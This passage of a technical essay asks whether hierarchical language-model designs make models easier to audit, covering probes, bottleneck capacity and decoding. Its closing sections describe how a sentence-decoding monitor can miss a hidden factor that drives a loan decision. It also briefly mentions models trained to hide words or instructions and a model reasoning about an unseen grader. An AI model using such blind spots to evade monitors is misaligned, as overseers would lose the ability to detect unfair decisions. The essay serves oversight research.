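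Other experiments on these models also don't test the coarse computation itself. Moving BLT's patch boundaries to the equals signs improved its arithmetic, which shows that the timing of the global model's runs matters but not what that model's vectors contain. The noise tests on the Large Concept Model's sentence vectors examined the decoder, not how the model uses a sentence to choose the next one.

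The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on a sentence-level model. Suppose a loan assessment contains the sentence "The applicant lives in Northfield" and the model predicts a refusal. The auditor replaces that sentence's vector with the vector for "The applicant lives in Southfield", changes nothing else, and checks whether the refusal becomes an approval. A few hundred such pairs, along with control pairs that change the wording but not the place, would show whether the place name the auditor can read in the vector affects the decision.

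## Whether flat transformers form similar levels by themselves

Premise 5 is that the levels that emerge in flat models do not give an auditor what designed levels give. Some results already count against it. Kniazev and Fijalkow changed a flat Sudoku model's moves by editing a few named directions. No one has done this with HRM's states. Zhang and McCoy read the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the single vector at its final period, in models not designed to produce sentence vectors.

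Zhang and McCoy also trained a small encoder to reproduce that vector from the sentence's parts. For "the actor will see the chef", the encoder received only three pairs (actor as subject, see as verb, chef as object). Its reconstructions accounted for over 60% of the variance in each of three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Flat models therefore seem to gather a simple sentence's main content in one vector. But every test sentence had the same form, with 77 possible occupations and five verbs, so this may not hold for a sentence with two clauses and an exception.

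### Word-sized units in a flat byte model

The most direct evidence for an emergent level comes from two experiments that Wang and colleagues reported in October 2026. This is the team that compared flat byte models with subword models, not the team that designed HRM. The experiments tested whether their 1-billion-parameter byte model internally uses units larger than bytes.

In the first experiment, they gave the model an instruction to copy a string, followed by the string twice. The strings were ten English phrases, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". Each had six five-letter words, so that word boundaries fell in the same places in every phrase. They removed the spaces, which left 30 bytes per phrase. For each byte of the second copy, they measured how the model's attention was spread over the first copy, averaging over all attention heads and phrases.

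In the middle layers, the model's attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive bytes of the copy attended to the same position. If the model were copying letter by letter, its attention would move forward one byte at a time. The vectors at those positions presumably summarise the letters before them. Similar patterns appeared with spaces, bars, semicolons or "and" between the words.

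Attention weights show where a model could be getting information, but the model may not need it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that forced part of the network to work on a shorter sequence, without any retraining. In the most successful version, it worked like this:

1. A separate byte model with 200 million parameters computes its loss at every byte of the prompt. The bytes with the highest losses, about one in four, each begin a new span.
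2. Layers 1 to 20 run on all the bytes as usual.
3. The byte vectors $h_i$ in each span $P_j$ are averaged: $z_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{i \in P_j} h_i$.
4. Layers 21 to 27 run on these averages only, and change each $z_j$ by some amount $\Delta_j$.
5. Each byte vector receives the change from the latest span that has already ended, $\hat h_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$.
6. Layer 28 runs on all the bytes and the model makes its prediction.

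A quarter of the network ran on text compressed about fourfold, yet scores on spelling exercises, exam questions and questions about images stayed close to normal. Performance began to recover only when the compression started at about layer 17 or later. With the same compression, the subword model did substantially worse for nearly every choice of layers.

This is stronger evidence than the attention maps because it comes from an intervention. It shows that seven late layers can work without a separate vector for each byte of the prompt. BLT has the same arrangement by design, but its compressed layers make up most of the network.

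The subword model's failure doesn't show that it lacks levels, because each of its merged vectors has to hold much more text than the byte model's. A subword token in these experiments averages 4.56 bytes, so merging four tokens puts about 18 bytes into one vector, while merging four bytes covers less than one token. Even after compression, the byte model has slightly more vectors for a given text than the uncompressed subword model. The byte model's emergent units are also about the size of a token, so they are no closer to a proposition or a plan than BLT's patches are.

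The byte model may also work with averaged vectors partly because its training began with averaged bytes, while the subword model had no such phase. Training a byte model on single bytes throughout would show how much that early phase matters.

The intervention also does not force the averages to carry the spelling, because step 5 adds the coarse result to the original byte vectors. Each newly generated byte counts as its own span, so only the prompt is compressed. A run that skipped layers 21 to 27 would show how much those layers contribute to these tasks. The spans come from the small model's losses, not from the positions found in the copying experiment, so the two experiments may concern different units.

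### Trees in the activations

A flat model can also represent a hierarchy. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked open models with up to 14 billion parameters to find the shortest path between two nodes in a small binary tree whose nodes were numbered at random. Suppose node 5 is the root, with children 0 and 3. Node 0 has children 6 and 2, and node 3 has children 4 and 1. The shortest path from node 6 to node 4 is then 6, 0, 5, 3, 4. Node 6 has a depth of 2 because it is two steps below the root, and its distance from node 4 is four steps.

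The team took the activations at each node number in the model's answer and kept the ten directions in which they varied most. A distance probe then learned a matrix $B$, with at most five rows, for which

$$\lVert B x_a - B x_b \rVert \approx \text{distance between nodes } a \text{ and } b .$$

A second probe learned one direction for depth. Both this probe and the distance probe predicted the structure of new examples better than controls with shuffled nodes, especially in layers 25 to 35 of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both were more accurate where the model had found the whole path. Probes trained on separate parts of the data found nearly the same directions. On deeper trees, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation with the true depth was only 0.2 to 0.3.

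To test whether the model uses this information, Dawes and colleagues removed the six probe directions from layer 31 and reran the model on problems it had solved. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions in which the activations varied most over the model's written reasoning. This is a demanding comparison because those high-variance directions carry a lot of information of every kind. In HRM, by contrast, removing the probe directions did no more damage than removing random ones.

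The results on ordinary reasoning are weaker. For school mathematics problems, another language model judged which earlier steps each step of a written solution depended on. The probes' best correlations in the reasoning model were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Removing the distance directions lowered that model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on problems it had solved, compared with 2.7 points for removing random directions. For a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points.

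On a benchmark task about the common ancestors of nodes, only 51.5% of the model's correct answers stayed correct after the probe directions were removed, compared with 72.7% after random directions were removed. But removing the probe directions also corrected 32.7% of the wrong answers, and overall accuracy stayed at 40.2%. This looks more like a general disturbance than the loss of a specific skill. Dawes and colleagues call the evidence outside the tree task exploratory. They also found that probes given more than ten directions predicted the tree better, so the six directions don't contain all of the model's information about the tree.

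These experiments found a hierarchy in the content of the activations, but not a division of labour between parts of the network, since the same vectors encode both depth and distance. The difference may not matter to an auditor, because six directions in one layer are a more precise place to look than the whole of HRM's slow state.

### Reading the next paragraph before it exists

Advocates of designed levels hope above all to find plans in a coarse stream. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary flat model. They took its activations at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to recover the second paragraph from them.

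One method copies the activations into a second run of the model that has no other context, and the model continues writing from there. The other trains a linear map from the activations to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph, and SONAR's decoder turns that vector into text. This map turns a flat model's activations into something like the Large Concept Model's coarse stream.

The table compares the recovered text with the real paragraph. Similarity is the cosine similarity of their text embeddings, and the other columns are based on a language model's judgments. Dashes mark figures that the paper's text doesn't give.

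| What produced the text | Similarity | Related subject or closer, % | Basic shared details, % | Details with supporting facts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.20 | 4 | – | – |
| First 5 tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 | – | 55 | 17 |
| First 10 tokens of the real paragraph | – | 51 | – | – |
| Copied activations | 0.43 | 43 | 52 | 15 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76 | 57 | 3 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99 | – | 79 |

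The linear map usually recovers the subject but almost never the specifics. By most of these measures, the activations are about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. In outlines of the whole document decoded from the activations at the end of the prompt, the subject matched at least loosely in 61% of cases, and even basic details matched in only 24%.

A second model, Gemma 2 9B, seems to form its plans late. When it wrote two paragraphs on different topics, text decoded just before the break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. An auditor looking for the second paragraph's plan during the first would have found almost nothing.

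Some of the apparent planning may be the linear map predicting the next paragraph from information about the text so far, which the activations at the break also contain. For example, the next paragraph of an essay on volcanoes will probably be about volcanoes. The low baseline in the table has no context, so it doesn't test for this. A fairer baseline would predict the next paragraph's vector from the previous paragraph's vector alone. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can appear to find plans that aren't there, and that the causal role of what they decoded needs more research.

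SentenceLens also turns intermediate states into readable sentences. In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 to predict sentence vectors before applying the tool, so they decoded a designed level, and their results are not evidence about ordinary flat models.

### Activations described in plain language

Other tools let an auditor read a flat model's activations without choosing a property in advance. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. In one test, this information was a word that the model hinted at but never wrote. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations.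 On models following a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%.

Free-form answers are harder to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of these answers were too generic to check.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a method that needs no questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One network describes an activation vector in English, and a second approximates the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the approximation accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that this process recovers about 0.6 to 0.8 of the activation for three Claude models, but argues that the measure compares vectors and doesn't check whether the description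 is true.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors commonly run these autoencoders before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, researchers used them to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. However, the descriptions often contain false claims, and producing one for every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

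Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by rewarding descriptions that a language model could verify. They had less success explaining why a model made a particular mistake, which matters a great deal in an audit. Their prompt to the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B contained 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they checked whether it would have done so without the mark, and asked a judge to work this out from the autoencoder's description. Neither longer training nor their improvements made the descriptions more useful for this task. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, an auditor who wants to know whether another address would have changed a loan decision should change the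 address and run the model again.

### Putting the hierarchy in the tool

An auditor who wants levels can also leave the model flat and build them into the tool. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, did this with a sparse autoencoder that has two tiers of features. A parent feature stands for a general concept, such as marriage, and has a small autoencoder of its own whose sub-features stand for narrower ones, such as divorce and engagement. The reconstruction of an activation vector $x$ is

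$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\Big( z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x)\Big).$$

The sum covers only the $k$ most active parents (32 in the experiments). Parent $j$ contributes its direction $d_j$ with strength $z_j$. The matrix $V_j$ projects $x$ into a small space specific to that parent, $\mathrm{SAE}_j$ selects one sub-feature there, and $U_j$ maps it back to the original space. The vector for "corgi" would be the direction for "dog" plus a correction for the breed. The breed feature can be active only when "dog" is, just as anything people call a corgi is also a dog.

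The team trained this autoencoder on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of the flat model Gemma 2 2B. With 64 sub-features per parent, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard autoencoder that needed four times the computation. It showed less absorption, in which a general feature such as "begins with S" fails to respond to some words because a narrower feature covers them. It also duplicated fewer features across languages. Between the eight strongest features for an English sentence and the eight for its French translation, an average of 8.4 of the 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

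So a hierarchical tool can describe a flat model somewhat more neatly than a flat tool can. But the tool's designers built in its two tiers, so it would have produced parent and child features from any activations it was trained on. Testing whether Gemma computes "dog" before the breed, or uses the distinction at all, requires interventions on the features. Muchane and colleagues also report that some features remain hard to interpret and that the reconstruction is far from perfect.

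A badly chosen hierarchy is easier to replace with this approach than with designed levels. An auditor can train another autoencoder in a few days without changing the model, whereas a designer would have to retrain the model.

### Known places and better tools

In a flat model, we don't know in advance which layers to examine. The most informative layers were 25 to 35 for trees in one model and roughly 60–80% of the way through the network for upcoming paragraphs in another. The most informative layers can differ even between closely related models. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoder on layer 24, but for six models fine-tuned to hide a word, it found the word more reliably in earlier layers.

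The best resolution also depends on what one is looking for. The hidden word showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens diluted it. When a model had invented a fact, the signs appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect. Building a model around patches or sentences would fix the resolution in advance, which could help or hurt detection.

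Searching for the best layer can also make the results look better than they are, as Dawes and colleagues acknowledge of their own work. With a designed level, the auditor can skip this search but must still find out what the level does. The roles of HRM's levels, for example, changed between Sudoku and mazes.

The tools for flat models are much more developed. Besides the methods above, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a computation and has been applied to models in commercial use. Some tools also work on more than one model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model.

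This lead comes more from where researchers have spent their time than from the architectures. Nothing obvious prevents researchers from training a natural language autoencoder on BLT's global transformer or on HRM-Text's slow state. Bolmo would be an easy place to start, since tools made for Olmo 3 might work on its global layers with little change.

No published experiment appears to audit a matched pair of flat and hierarchical models. Wang and colleagues compared their flat byte model with BLT and H-Net, but only by how the loss was distributed over bytes. The loss was below 0.1 bits at 56.6% of bytes in the flat model, 59.2% in BLT, and 55.8% and 56.2% in two H-Nets. The models were therefore similar in how much of the text they predicted easily, but the comparison did not examine their activations.

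Suitable pairs of models already exist. For example, HRM-Text and a looped transformer with the same number of parameters were trained on the same amount of text. Someone could fine-tune both models to hide the same words, give each model to a different group of auditors with the same tools and the same amount of time, and count how many words each group finds.

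## Whether everything must pass through the coarse stream

Premise 6 requires the coarse stream to be a bottleneck. Every route from input to output must pass through it, and it must be narrow enough that the auditor doesn't have to search through an encoded copy of the whole input.

Learning theorists use a similar name, the information bottleneck principle, for a different idea. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct output and $Z$ the activations, the principle is to minimise

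$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Training of this kind makes $Z$ forget details of the input that don't help with the task. It concerns what a network keeps, whereas an auditor who wants a guarantee needs to know what the wiring lets through. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* uses the term in roughly the learning-theory sense when it describes the slow readout of recursive puzzle networks as an information bottleneck that discourages memorising. That description does not imply that the slow state is narrow.

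### Following the wiring

Patch models fail the unavoidability test by design, because they let fine detail bypass the coarse stream. In Hwang and colleagues' H-Net, the encoder compresses the text for the main network and also preserves fine detail for the decoder. That detail passes through a separate learned linear map, so it can differ from what enters the main network, and an auditor can't infer one from the other.

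The bypass in BLT can also cover long distances. Pagnoni and colleagues use a 512-byte attention window, which is enough to connect a decision to an address a few lines earlier. Edman and Fraser count at most one encoder layer and nine decoder layers in such models. With that many layers and a 512-byte window, a byte could influence a prediction about 5,000 bytes later without passing through the global model. In the decoder that Kallini and colleagues describe, each byte can attend to all earlier ones, so the bypass spans the whole text.

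Some recent designs have a smaller bypass. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes LOCAL64, a model of about 350 million parameters that encodes each four-byte patch separately and runs 26 global layers on the patches. Its decoder receives the global output and the preceding raw bytes, but none of the encoder's activations. The decoder has two layers with a 64-byte window, so raw bytes can influence a prediction without passing through the global layers only if they are within about 130 bytes of it. An auditor could rule out this direct influence from a distant paragraph, but not from earlier in the same sentence.

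Sentence-level models come closer to passing everything through the coarse stream. In the Large Concept Model and SONAR-LLM, anything in an earlier sentence that affects the next one must pass through the sentence vectors, because SONAR's decoder receives only one vector for each sentence. The decoder also uses the words it has already generated in the current sentence, but any information they carry from earlier sentences came through that vector.

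The decoder can still add content from its own weights. Duquenne and colleagues caution that a decoder may use its skill as a language model to restore information that the sentence vector doesn't contain. For example, if a vector encodes only that someone visited the capital of France, the decoder might write "Paris". No information from the input has bypassed the vector in this case, but an auditor who traces a biased phrase in the output back to the vector may not find the bias there, because it is in the decoder.

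#### The slow state of HRM

HRM computes its answer from the slow state alone, so every route crosses the final slow state. Earlier slow states are avoidable. In the four-step segment described above, one route from the puzzle to the answer is

$$\tilde x \to z_L^3 \to z_L^4 \to z_H^4 \to \hat y,$$

which never touches $z_H^2$. The puzzle enters again at every fast step, and the fast state carries its contents from one segment to the next. An auditor who reads the slow state halfway through a run therefore sees only part of what will determine the answer. The maze experiments show that this matters in practice, because replacing the fast state partway through could redirect the route.

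The fast state is also unavoidable, but in a different way. The update rules in Es'kin and Smorkalov show that HRM's slow state receives all its information about the puzzle through the fast state, and the same is true of TRM. If every unavoidable state were worth reading, an auditor would have as much reason to read the fast state after every cycle as to read the slow state at the end.

An unavoidable state is also easy to create near the output. In a flat transformer, every route to the next token passes through the last layer's vector at the current position. That vector isn't a good account of the model's reasoning, because the reasoning is over by then. HRM's final slow state has the same drawback, since decoding it produces the answer the auditor already has.

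| Design | Route around the coarse stream | Is the coarse stream unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel-Transformer, as a classifier | None | Yes |
| Hourglass | Full-length token vectors | No |
| SpaceByte | The byte-level residual stream | No |
| BLT | Byte vectors from the encoder, then attention between bytes | No |
| LOCAL64 | Raw bytes, over a short distance | No |
| H-Net | Encoder outputs, at every stage | No |
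| Large Concept Model, SONAR-LLM | None from earlier sentences | Yes |
| HRM, TRM | The fast state | Only at the final readout |
| HRM-Text, Mimir | The fast state | Only at the start and the end |

### How much the bypass matters

Ablations by Nawrot and colleagues suggest that the bypass in Hourglass carries a lot of important information, so we can't assume it is harmless. They varied the number of full-length layers before the shortening and after the restoration, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text.

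| Full-length layers before | Full-length layers after | Loss, bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.460 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.189 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.176 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.171 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.128 |

The model in the top row still has a very small bypass, the embedding of the preceding character. Adding two full-length layers after the restoration lets the model combine these embeddings across positions and lowers the loss by 0.284 bits. By comparison, when Nawrot and colleagues kept two full-length layers on each side and raised the number of coarse layers from one to sixteen, the loss fell by only 0.068 bits, from 1.164 to 1.096, so a model with very little coarse computation did nearly as well as one with much more. The bypass may matter less in a model that writes long arguments, because these small models predict single characters, and the preceding few letters are especially useful for that.

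BLT gives less direct evidence. In one version, the small decoder drafts bytes past the end of a patch, and the full model then checks them. This version saves so much memory traffic that many of the drafted bytes must be passing the check. For those bytes, the decoder reached the same result as the full model while using an out-of-date output from the global model. Many of them were probably easy to predict, such as the rest of a word, and an auditor would care more about the bytes that failed the check.

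The fine stream's contribution also depends on the task. In Edman and Fraser's 12-layer models, scores on letter exercises fell from 94.0% with no middle layers working on words to 37.8% with six, 27.1% with eight and zero with ten, while scores on general benchmarks changed little. The byte-level residual stream ran through all these networks, so the letters were always available, but fewer layers were left to process them. An auditor who read only the word-level activations probably couldn't explain how such a model edits a word. For general questions, the coarse layers can apparently do most of the processing, although the scores don't measure how much information still bypasses them.

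A more direct test would leave the trained model unchanged and swap the contents of its bypass. In H-Net, an auditor could replace the learned linear map's output with its output for another text, keep the coarse stream fixed, and see which predictions change.

### How much one vector can hold

Sentence vectors are unavoidable, but their nominal capacity far exceeds the size of a sentence. A vector of 1,024 numbers can nominally hold 16,384 bits, while a sentence of 100 characters takes 800 bits as plain bytes, about a twentieth of that. Its information content is lower still, because much of English is predictable. The best Hourglass model of Nawrot and colleagues achieved 0.98 bits per character on Wikipedia text. At that rate, the sentence contains about 98 bits, and the vector has nominal room for about 167 such sentences.

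HRM has far more room to spare. At 16 bits per number, the 41,472 numbers in its slow state on Sudoku come to 663,552 bits. Writing down a digit from 1 to 9 for each of the 81 cells takes

$$81 \times \log_2 9 \approx 257 \text{ bits}.$$

The slow state can nominally hold about 2,600 solutions. Only about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ completed grids obey the rules, so a code that covered just those would need 73 bits per grid.

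#### Why the usable room is smaller

A network can't use all of this capacity. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values. But if the next layer responds differently to only four ranges of values, the number carries at most 2 bits, and a vector of 1,024 such numbers carries at most 2,048. Capacity is also lost when several vectors stand for the same text, since each could have stood for a different text.

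Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can reproduce from one vector. They placed a single vector in front of a text and, keeping the model's weights fixed, adjusted the numbers in the vector until the model predicted the text correctly or they reached 5,000 steps. They repeated this with 50 texts of each length tested.

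Part of any text is predictable without the vector, so counting words would give the vector too much credit. Kuratov and colleagues instead compared the model's total loss on the text without the vector and with it:

$$C = H_{\text{model}} - H_{\text{model + vector}} .$$

If a model needs 500 bits to predict a passage without the vector and 70 bits with the vector in front, the vector has supplied 430 bits. The table shows the average number of bits supplied for book passages and for random words, and the longest book passage that the model could reproduce with at least 99% of tokens correct.

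| Model that reads the vector | Numbers in the vector | Nominal room, bits | Book text, bits | Random words, bits | Longest book passage, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 16,384 | 431 | 630 | 96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 793 | 1,108 | 160 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 512 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 1,568 |

On book text, the models used between 2% and 8% of their vectors' nominal capacity. Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 1B have vectors of the same width, but Llama used 2.7 times as much of that capacity. Usable capacity therefore depends on the network that reads the vector, so an auditor can't calculate it from the wiring alone.

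Even the lowest figure is large compared with a sentence. A vector as wide as SONAR's held 431 bits, more than four times the 98 bits in the example above. If SONAR's vectors could hold as much, one that decodes to "The applicant lives in Northfield" would have room for several other facts. Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, whereas the Large Concept Model would spread a text of that length over several hundred.

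However, Kuratov and colleagues searched for the best vector for each text, which took up to 20 minutes. Ordinary encoders compute a vector in one pass, and they say these rarely pack more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. That is about the length of a short sentence, so these vectors may have much less room to spare. But the version of SONAR trained to copy its input shows that a one-pass encoder can at least fit nearly all of a sentence's wording into 1,024 numbers. The figures above suggest what a vector could hold if training rewarded filling it.

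### What narrower designs cost

Translation gets measurably worse when the decoder receives one vector instead of one per token. The translation model that SONAR started from scored 35.2 for translation into English and 24.9 for translation out of it, on the same kind of word-overlap score as in the SONAR table above. SONAR, with a single vector and a decoder trained further, scored 32.7 and 21.6, which is 7% and 13% lower. Some of the loss may come from SONAR's other training goals, but a version trained only to translate through one vector also scored below the original model, at 33.2 and 21.1.

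A designer who wanted a narrower stream could replace the vector with entries chosen from lists. The quantised versions of the Large Concept Model do this with 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each. Each choice carries $\log_2 8192 = 13$ bits, so the whole code carries at most 832 bits, a twentieth of the vector's nominal capacity. These codes lost some of the sentences' wording, and the quantised models wrote worse stories than the diffusion models, though the two kinds of model also differ in how they predict. Even 832 bits is enough to spell out a 100-character sentence letter by letter.

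Another method is to add random noise to the vector. If a number varies with variance $S$ and the noise has variance $N$, it can carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{S}{N}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

When the signal and noise have equal variance, the limit is half a bit per number, or 512 bits for a vector of 1,024 numbers. Lowering the limit to 100 bits would require noise with about seven times the variance of the signal. Nobody appears to have measured how much noise this strong would degrade the performance of a sentence-level model. Many SONAR vectors decode to a quite different sentence after a small disturbance, so the encoder and decoder would at least need retraining.

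Text is narrower still. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits, so a sentence of 20 tokens carries at most 340, and a person can read it. One model could read a loan application and write a one-sentence note, and a second model could decide from the note alone. An ordinary model that writes notes for itself can still attend to the application while it decides, so its decision need not depend only on the notes. The loss in performance from using only the note would depend on how much of the input the task needs. It would probably be greatest for tasks that need exact details, since a short note would have to leave out most numbers. Dragunov and colleagues found such details hard to pass even through SONAR-LLM's sentence vectors.

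Narrowing can also help when training data are scarce, as STRM's slow-channel readout did on Sudoku.

### What happens before and after the bottleneck

A bottleneck that is both unavoidable and narrow would give an auditor a real guarantee. If the output $Y$ depends on the input $X$ only through $Z$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z),$$

so the output can't reveal more about the input than the bottleneck does. If $Z$ contained no trace of an applicant's address, the address could not have affected the decision.

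In practice $Z$ will often contain a mixture. Suppose the model reduces a loan application to a single risk score and approves the loan if the score is below 0.5. This is about as narrow as a bottleneck can be, and an auditor can read it without any tools. If a rejected applicant's score is 0.7, the auditor knows everything the decision was based on, but not whether the address raised the score from 0.4 to 0.7, because any such effect came before the bottleneck. To find out, the auditor would have to change the address and run the model again, as with any flat model.

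The computation after the bottleneck is hidden as well. An auditor can't tell from the score that the cut-off is 0.5, or whether 0.7 leads to a refusal or a higher interest rate. Sentence-level models have the same limitation on a larger scale. An auditor can read the sentences that enter the Large Concept Model and the sentence that leaves it, but the seven billion parameters in between determine what it writes next.

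## Whether the coarse stream can be read and monitored

Premise 6 also requires that an auditor can read the coarse stream. Sentence-level concept models meet this requirement best, because a decoder can turn every concept vector back into a sentence. Decoding a patch vector would give a few bytes at most, and decoding HRM's slow state gives a partly solved puzzle.

### How a monitor would use decoded sentences

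A monitor is a program, often a language model itself, that checks another system while it runs. With a concept model that assesses loan applications, it could work like this:

1. The concept model predicts the next concept vector.
2. The decoder turns the vector into a sentence.
3. The monitor reads the sentence along with the earlier ones and scores it for signs of unfair treatment.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the program stops and calls a person.

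In today's concept models, though, the decoded sentences are the output, so the monitor would read the same text as the user, as it could with an ordinary language model. Decoding gives the monitor more to read only when the model produces vectors that users never see. For example, Barrault and colleagues tried paragraph plans, which a monitor could read before any of the paragraph exists. The monitor would matter most for a model that worked through twenty hidden concept vectors before giving a one-sentence answer.

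### Decoding errors

On average, SONAR's decoder is quite accurate. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (Shardlow, 2025) encoded sentences from two collections and then decoded them. The decoded sentences' average score on BLEURT, a learned measure of how well one text preserves the meaning of another, was 0.92 for one collection and 0.82 to 0.86 for the other. Reading difficulty changed by at most a quarter of a school grade.

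Small error rates add up over a chain of reasoning. If the decoder preserved the decisive detail of each sentence 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would preserve all the decisive details in a chain of twenty sentences only 67% of the time.

Newer vectors may reduce the problem. Janeiro and colleagues report that translation through OmniSONAR's single vectors outperformed NLLB-3B, a dedicated translation model, on several benchmarks. But a monitor still can't tell which parts of a fluent sentence came from the vector and which the decoder filled in.

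### Small changes to a vector

Barrault and colleagues measured how easily noise changes the sentence that a vector decodes to. For a piece of text $w$ with the rescaled vector $x$, they mixed in random noise $\epsilon$ and decoded the result into a new text $w_{\alpha,\epsilon}$:

$$x_{\alpha,\epsilon} = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\big[\mathrm{score}(w,\, w_{\alpha,\epsilon})\big].$$

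The score was either overlap in wording or similarity in meaning, the latter computed with a separate encoder. The test covered nine noise levels, from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $0.9$. As noise increased, overlap in wording fell faster than similarity in meaning, so some sentences kept their general sense after losing their exact words. As described earlier, numbers, links and identifiers were among the details most easily lost.

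The result also depended on the decoder. One that the team had trained on noisy vectors degraded much more slowly than the original, which is good for generating text. For a monitor, a decoder that ignores small differences between vectors gives steadier readings, but it may also hide differences that the concept model uses.

Much weaker noise can change an amount. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, took a sentence from a US regulation that estimated costs at 29 million dollars, with a range of 7.7 to 87 million. They added noise of about 0.001 to each of the vector's 1,024 numbers. The estimate of 29 million stayed the same, but the range became 77 to 87 million in two of the noise draws and 7.7 to 8.7 million in another. They do not show what the vector decodes to without noise, so the decoder alone may have caused some of these errors. But the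 draws differ from one another, so the noise had some effect. A careful monitor could notice that 29 million lies outside both altered ranges, but this check would miss a changed amount that fitted the rest of its sentence.

### Vectors that no sentence would produce

SONAR's encoder computes vectors from real sentences, but a concept model predicts them, and its predictions can fall between the vectors of real sentences. Kersting and colleagues took two restaurant reviews, one calling the food terrible and the service slow, the other calling the food excellent and the service prompt. The vector halfway between them decoded to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow." A concept model with high uncertainty about which review comes next might predict such a vector. The monitor would then read a definite claim that appears in neither review and miss the model's uncertainty.

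The monitor can check for this by encoding the decoded sentence and measuring how far the result is from the prediction $\hat x$:

$$r = \lVert \hat{x} - \mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(\hat{x})) \rVert .$$

A large $r$ means that the sentence describes the vector poorly. In the similar round trip described earlier, the distance to the actual next sentence rose for Base-LCM but hardly changed for the diffusion model, so diffusion seems to produce more natural vectors on average. But a monitor has to judge individual sentences, and an average is little help with that.

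### Different vectors that decode to the same sentence

A deep decoder like SONAR's can turn different vectors into the same sentence. Duquenne and colleagues say the designers of an earlier system, LASER, used a shallow decoder partly to avoid this. For example, when Kersting and colleagues moved a quarter of the way from the vector for "I like to run in the park" toward the one for "I like to walk in the library", the decoded sentence was still about running in the park.

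This is harmless if the concept model treats such vectors alike, but it may not. Suppose concept vectors have only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The decoder uses only $x_1$, and writes "The applicant has a steady income" whenever $x_1$ is above 0.5. The second number is a trace of the applicant's address from an earlier sentence. The concept model approves the loan in its next sentence if $x_1 - 4x_2$ is above zero.

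| Applicant | Vector | What the monitor reads | $x_1 - 4x_2$ | Next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.1) | The applicant has a steady income. | 0.6 | Approval |
| B | (1.0, 0.4) | The applicant has a steady income. | −0.6 | Refusal |

The monitor reads the same reason in both cases, although the address decided the second. The round trip would reveal this. If encoding the sentence gives (1.0, 0.1), then $r$ is 0 for applicant A and 0.3 for applicant B. Replacing B's vector with the re-encoded one would also change the refusal to an approval.

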